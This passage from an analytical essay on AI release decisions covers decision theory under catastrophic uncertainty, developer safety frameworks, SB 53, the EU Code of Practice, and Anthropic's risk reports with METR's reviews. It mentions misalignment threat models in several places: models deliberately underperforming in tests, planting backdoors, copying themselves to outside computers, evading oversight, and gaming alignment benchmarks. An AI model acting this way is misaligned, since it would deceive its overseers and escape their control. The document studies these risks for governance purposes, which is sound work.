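In the running example, suppose there is a 30% chance that full release adds 0.4 percentage points of risk and a 70% chance that it adds none. Full release is worth −$220 million in the bad case and $180 million in the good one, an average of $60 million. If the company could find out first, it would choose full release only in the good case, which would raise the average to 0.7 × $180 million = $126 million. Finding out is therefore worth up to $66 million. A three-month delay costing $10 million a month would reduce that to $36 million, before subtracting the cost of the study itself.

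Real studies can give wrong results. If this one detected a real danger 80% of the time and raised a false alarm 10% of the time, its value before costs would fall from $66 million to about $40 million.

The table shows how the value of a perfect study depends on what the company believes beforehand.

| Chance that full release adds 0.4 points | Best choice without a study | Value of that choice | Value of finding out |
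|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Full release | $180 million | 0 |
| 1% | Full release | $176 million | $2.2 million |
| 30% | Full release | $60 million | $66 million |
| 45% | Either | 0 | $99 million |
| 90% | Staged release | 0 | $18 million |

A study is worth most when the company is undecided. The company in the top row has never considered the catastrophe, so it would pay nothing to investigate it, even though the danger might be real. A company can use the value of refinement to decide how much to spend investigating a doubt, but the doubt has to come from another source, such as a premortem or an outside critic.

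Poh and Horvitz distinguish three ways to refine a model. Quantitative refinement improves its probabilities and utilities. Conceptual refinement splits a broad outcome into narrower ones or adds an option. Structural refinement adds something that affects the probabilities, such as a weather forecast. They illustrate these with a party that could be held indoors or outdoors. Outcomes are rated from 0 (outdoors in the rain) to 1 (outdoors in the sun). The host should go indoors if the chance of rain is above roughly 39%. If he thinks the true chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 50%, working it out exactly is worth about 0.02 on that scale.

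In a more detailed version, the host thinks of a third option, the porch. He first guesses its value at 0.614, below the 0.620 for outdoors. Thinking harder about the porch is still worth about 0.006, because it might turn out to be better than he expects. For the same reason, a company that has compared only full and staged release could benefit from working out a third plan that looks slightly worse at first.

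Poh and Horvitz choose what to work on by subtracting the cost of each refinement from its value. They carry out the best one and repeat until none is worth its cost. They admit that looking only one step ahead can stop the work too early. For instance, a list of attackers and an estimate of what each could do might be valuable only together. The method also depends on predicting what further modelling will show. Poh and Horvitz suspected that experienced analysts could make such predictions, but had not yet tested this in real decisions.

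### Choosing when nobody can defend a probability

Sometimes the company identifies the catastrophe but cannot defend any estimate of its probability. Under 2003 US guidance on economic analysis, agencies in this position should describe several plausible scenarios and any information that suggests which is most likely. The government revised the guidance in 2023 but returned to the 2003 version in January 2025. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) criticizes the 2003 version for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them, and reviews several rules for choosing without probabilities.

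Maximin chooses the option with the best worst result. Minimax regret compares each option with the best option in the same scenario and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table compares the two rules in three invented scenarios, with each plan's expected value in millions of dollars. In the last scenario, staged release leaves the world exposed to a catastrophe that full release would have prevented.

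| Plan | No danger | Release is dangerous | Delay is dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 180 | −320 | 180 | −320 | 220 |
| Staged release | 0 | −100 | −300 | −300 | 480 |
| Security teams first | 80 | −150 | 30 | −150 | 150 |

If the company can choose only between full and staged release, maximin selects staged release because its worst result is $20 million better, but minimax regret selects full release because staged release could yield $480 million less.

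Farber calls maximin a blunt tool, particularly when caution means giving up a lot. He is more sympathetic to a rule that averages each option's best and worst results, with weight α on the worst. Between full and staged release, this rule favours full release unless α is above 0.9. Farber likes the rule because it is simple and makes the value judgment visible to the officials responsible for it. But it ignores every result between the best and the worst, and the evidence doesn't determine α.

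All three rules can also depend on which worst case someone imagines. Suppose an opponent of full release adds a scenario in which it has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Its worst result falls to about −$100 billion, and both maximin and minimax regret now reject it, however far-fetched the scenario is. A supporter could then reverse the choice again by adding an even larger disaster from delay. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators that a war game that ends with the world's destruction should not automatically lead to the strictest possible rules, and that any such exercise should also consider how people would respond to the threat.

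Farber's answer is to include only cases plausible enough to be worth considering. This is sensible, but it reintroduces probability, because a committee that excludes a scenario as implausible has applied an unstated probability threshold. The earlier objections to such thresholds apply here too.

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, depends less on a single worst case. Analysts use a computer to test each plan under hundreds to hundreds of thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for plans that do reasonably well in most of them, then search the results for the conditions in which those plans fail. They redesign the plans to handle those conditions and test them again.

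The redesign may be the most useful step. In the table, full release fails when the release is dangerous, and staged release fails when delay is dangerous. Giving the system to security teams first, so that they can repair software before attackers have access, reduces both problems. This plan has the best worst result and the smallest maximum regret, so maximin and minimax regret now select the same plan. It is not the best plan in any of the three scenarios, so an analyst looking for the best plan in the most likely scenario would have rejected it.

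Robust decision making probably needs the most resources of these checks, since it requires a computer model of the whole decision and many runs. Analysts change the model's input numbers from run to run, such as how many customers sign up or how often the system fails. If the model has no way for a shared fault to halt thousands of payment systems on the same day, even a hundred thousand runs will not include that disaster.

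## How do developers and regulators treat rare catastrophes when deciding on release?

Developers of the most capable AI systems mostly decide on release using thresholds rather than expected values. They test whether a system has certain dangerous abilities and, if it does, require stronger safeguards before releasing it. Rules in Europe and California build on this practice. Neither set of rules requires a developer to compare two release plans, so a catastrophe might affect the decision only if it falls under a listed danger and is large enough to count.

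### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets similar levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a written argument for its safety before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has thresholds, including one for AI that doubles the pace of research progress.

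Researchers at SaferAI criticise this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They point out that company thresholds measure what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. The break-even check also needs the recommended option's lead, the size of the loss and the added chance of catastrophe, none of which an ability threshold includes. Suppose two systems have the same abilities, and full release of either would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $100 million. If full release has a lead of $180 million for one system and $20 million for the other, it is worthwhile only for the first, but the threshold gives the same answer for both.

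Leaving out benefits helps because the people who estimate a product's earnings often want it released. A company that fixes its risk threshold in advance cannot use an optimistic sales forecast to justify exceeding it. The threshold also restrains owners who would bear only part of a catastrophic loss.

But the threshold can miss dangers that depend on how people use the system. A model with modest abilities could do more damage with a billion users than a stronger one with a thousand testers. Murray and colleagues add that an ability may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with another ability or tool. Small risks also add up across models that each stay just below the threshold, as they do when regulators ignore small probabilities.

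Aviation regulators directly limit the probability of a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues cite an American rule under which any failure that would prevent continued safe flight must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. An AI developer would need a credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe before it could apply a limit like this.

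Developers can also change their thresholds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds between its February and August 2026 risk reports. One had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, and it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may separate the worst dangers more clearly from lesser ones, but it does not change the expected loss from releasing a given model.

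### Which catastrophes count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

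- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law does not set a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must not release a model.

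The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. A thousand unrelated frauds costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would meet the definition. The list of causes also excludes some sudden disasters, such as the shared fault described earlier that halts thousands of companies' payment systems on the same day. The table shows how three sets of rules would treat that fault if it cost $100 billion.

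| Rules | Loss that counts | Do they cover the payments fault? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Probably not, because the cause is not on the list |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No, because the loss is too small and the cause is outside the tracked areas |
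| EU Code of Practice | No fixed amount | Possibly, if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |

OpenAI tracks a type of danger only if it meets five conditions, including that the company can measure it. It studies some other dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, without setting the same thresholds for them. Requiring measurability avoids meaningless scores, but a danger that is hard to measure may be just as likely and as severe as one that is easy to measure.

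### Benefits and competitors

Some developers take their rivals' actions into account in their safety frameworks. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

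Expected utility partly supports this reasoning, because a company should count only the difference its own choice makes. Suppose two companies have similar systems, and the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe is 0.1% if both stage their releases, 0.5% if only one releases fully and 0.6% if both do. If the rival stages its release, full release adds $400 million in expected losses, more than the $180 million it gains, but if the rival has already released fully, full release adds only $100 million and is the better choice.

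The same reasoning can leave everyone worse off. If each company expects the other to release fully, both will do so, together gaining $360 million and adding $500 million in expected losses. They could avoid this by agreeing to stage both releases, but not through a clause that lets each company respond to the other. OpenAI's conditions make such a response harder to justify, although OpenAI decides whether they are met.

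Benefits get less attention than competitors in these frameworks, but Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company, which Mowshowitz comments on in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such benefits could help justify the company's existence, but they have little bearing on the choice between full and staged release, because the company would continue to operate under either plan.

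### Modelling, estimating and accepting risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies extra obligations to the most advanced general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following its 2025 Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code first identifies systemic risks, meaning risks from highly capable models that can spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, rights or society. It must always consider loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it must also look for other risks. This makes the Code broader than SB 53, but a developer could still miss an unlisted catastrophe if it searches poorly.

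The developer then describes scenarios, tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It can express the result in numbers, in words or in a risk matrix, which has the problems already described. Finally, it compares each risk with acceptance criteria it set in advance. If any risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed as planned. It might add safeguards, restrict the release or withdraw the model.

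These steps are closer to a detailed decision model than a threshold is, but the Code lets developers base their criteria on a model's abilities, so a company can carry out the modelling and still decide by a threshold. The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty but does not fix its size. In the running example, if estimates could be ten times too low, a company that can accept an added chance of 0.18 percentage points should require an estimate below 0.018 percentage points.

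The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. It says SB 53 likewise leaves most details of risk assessment to developers.

### Combining expert estimates by simulation

Murray and colleagues propose a method that would fit the European steps. An analyst chooses representative scenarios, breaks each into quantities that experts can estimate, and estimates the risk without AI. She then chooses indicators of AI's contribution, such as test scores, and asks experts how each quantity would change at a given score. Finally, she combines all the estimates.

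For cyberattacks, the yearly expected damage is

attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that without AI, 20 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to $60 million, so AI adds $40 million. An analyst comparing release plans should use staged release as the baseline.

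The experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. They work independently at first, then discuss and revise their answers. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from these ranges and multiplies the values together, which produces a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure. The analyst can then report, for example, the chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

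Murray and colleagues advise modelling tail risks separately. One reason to do so is that the experts' answers may contain almost no information about the tail. Suppose the experts agree that half of successful attacks cost more than $10 million and 5% cost more than $100 million. The table shows two standard distributions that fit both statements exactly.

| | Log-normal distribution | Power law |
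|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than $10 million | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of more than $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of more than $100 billion | About 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average damage | $27 million | Infinite without a cap |

If the analyst caps the damage at $100 billion, the power law's average is about $55 million, roughly twice the log-normal average. More simulation runs cannot show which distribution is right, so the analyst needs separate evidence about how the worst attacks could happen and what would limit their damage.

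The choice of scenarios can also leave out catastrophes. Murray and colleagues select combinations of an attacker, a target and a method of attack. A cyber model built this way would include a criminal who shuts down payment systems, but not an accidental fault that does the same damage. Murray and colleagues intend the method for the Code's four named risks and do not claim it works for diffuse harms that develop over time through chains of events, such as labour market disruption.

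### Open questions about coverage, independence and validation

Jackson and colleagues ask how much of the range of possible harms a set of models needs to cover and how detailed each model should be. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, which involve more variables and interactions than existing methods can handle. More scenarios help only if they differ in ways that matter, since published lists of AI risks already contain many overlapping entries.

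They also note that simpler models often treat their variables as independent. This can make even the average wrong. Suppose attackers will make either 10 or 190 attempts in a year, with equal probability, and their chance of success will be either 0.2% or 3.8%. If the two quantities are independent, the expected number of successes is 100 × 2% = 2. But a freely shared technique for getting around a model's safeguards could raise both at once. If high always goes with high and low with low, the expected number is

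(10 × 0.2% + 190 × 3.8%) / 2 = 3.62

Bayesian networks, which represent how one event changes the probability of another, can include such links. But they need more estimates from experts, and Jackson and colleagues warn that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get.

Validating a model's predictions may be the hardest of these problems for rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues suggest that analysts should review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears. This works for common cyberattacks, but even decades of experience provide only weak evidence about whether a prediction about rare catastrophes was right, as the record of nuclear reactors showed.

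Loss of human control is even harder to assess. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk, even over months.

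### Benefit-cost analysis in American government

The 2003 American guidance mentioned earlier is the White House's Circular A-4, which is in force again. It applies to rules that federal agencies write, so an agency would use it to analyse a rule about product releases, but it does not cover a company's own decision to release a product. It requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year.

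The return to the 2003 version reduces how much a distant catastrophe counts. The 2023 revision generally discounted future costs and benefits at 2% a year, while the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. A $100 billion loss in 30 years is worth about $55 billion today at 2%, $41 billion at 3% and $13 billion at 7%. An agency could therefore include a catastrophe in its analysis and still discount most of the loss.

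*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed that the circular include instructions on catastrophic and existential risks. At the time, no public cost-benefit assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned AI, and the Supreme Court had allowed agencies to round some small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. Under the proposal, agencies would quantify such risks and also justify their policies in words.

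He rejects the view that some probabilities are too uncertain to estimate, because even an official who chooses to do nothing about a danger is implicitly judging how likely it is. He also rejects rules based only on avoiding the worst case. Suppose a heart drug would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of causing serious long-term harm that the trials missed. A regulator who considered only the worst case would have to reject it. Such a rule is also little help against pandemics, because no available policy removes the danger completely.

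Phillips-Robins does not trust the numbers alone either, because of the problems with fat tails and fanaticism described earlier. He points out that combining estimates with a prior view, the remedy for the optimizer's curse, can make a sufficiently extravagant claim count for less than a modest one. Suppose policies are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the standard error of each estimate is as large as the estimate itself. With bell curves for both, an estimate of x should then be adjusted to

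100x / (100 + x²)

An estimate of 10 becomes 5, but an estimate of 100 becomes about 1 and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.1. This shrinkage is a good reason to be sceptical of Pascal's mugger, but it depends on a thin-tailed starting view, in which a policy worth 1,000 is practically impossible. If a danger may have a fat tail, an analyst who starts from that view would dismiss the catastrophe before looking at the evidence.

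Requiring reasons in words has a similar weakness. An official can reject an implausible claim by asking how the harm would happen, but may also reject a real danger because it is unfamiliar. Asking for a step-by-step causal chain is a better test than asking whether a story feels convincing, because other people can check each step.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows in unusual detail how a developer models catastrophe. Its section on misalignment covers harm a model could do with its access inside an organisation, such as altering the results of safety research. The most capable model it covers, Model 2, was for internal use only. A decision table that started with public release would have left out any harm from such a model.

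The misalignment section considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including backdoors in code, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference in government decisions. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that Anthropic divides the expected harm into three parts:

total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately

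The middle term covers catastrophes that Anthropic has not listed, and Anthropic rates it as low. The LessWrong summary criticizes the argument for this rating as unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and listed the best ones it could find. The fault-tree experiments described earlier support that doubt, since even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to missing causes.

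For the eight pathways, Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from severe misalignment it may have missed. It then considers how likely each type is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm.

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
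| Unknown, only in certain situations | Low, combined with expected harm | See left | Low |

Ratings in words are hard to compare with a break-even probability. If three "low" terms each meant 3%, their product would be about 0.003%, far below the running example's break-even of 0.18 percentage points. If each meant 20%, the product would be 0.8%, which is well above it.

The ratings are also not independent. Many depend on the assumption that the models probably can't evade Anthropic's oversight, which would make a lack of evidence for misalignment a sign that there is little of it. If that assumption is wrong, several ratings will be too low at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the section's limitations.

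Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk as low, up from very low in February. The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It raised the rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Senior staff disagreed about the change.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. This judgement was based mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason may not apply to the next model, so a company that releases a more capable system cannot assume that the risk is still low.

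They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", because they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A risk can be more likely low than high even when the argument that it is low is weak. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and Anthropic's methods never raise a false alarm. If the methods would detect a high risk nine times out of ten, a finding of low risk reduces that chance to about 2%. If they would detect it only three times out of ten, the chance falls to about 15%. The risk is probably low in both cases, but only the more sensitive methods come close to ruling out a high risk.

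The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get employee-like access for future assessments and that it would not be able to veto their reports.

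Broad outcome categories can also hide a danger. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. A decision model with only two categories, full automation and no full automation, would class that danger as harmless.

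After seeing much more internal information, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A threshold can therefore give its warning too late if the company needs months to establish whether a model has crossed it.

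Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions.

Anthropic found another omission itself. The February risk report had not considered risks from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

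Anthropic later used one of its models to search the exchanges for harmful biological content. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that remained after excluding its own teams' work and deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. Even so, it revised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought.
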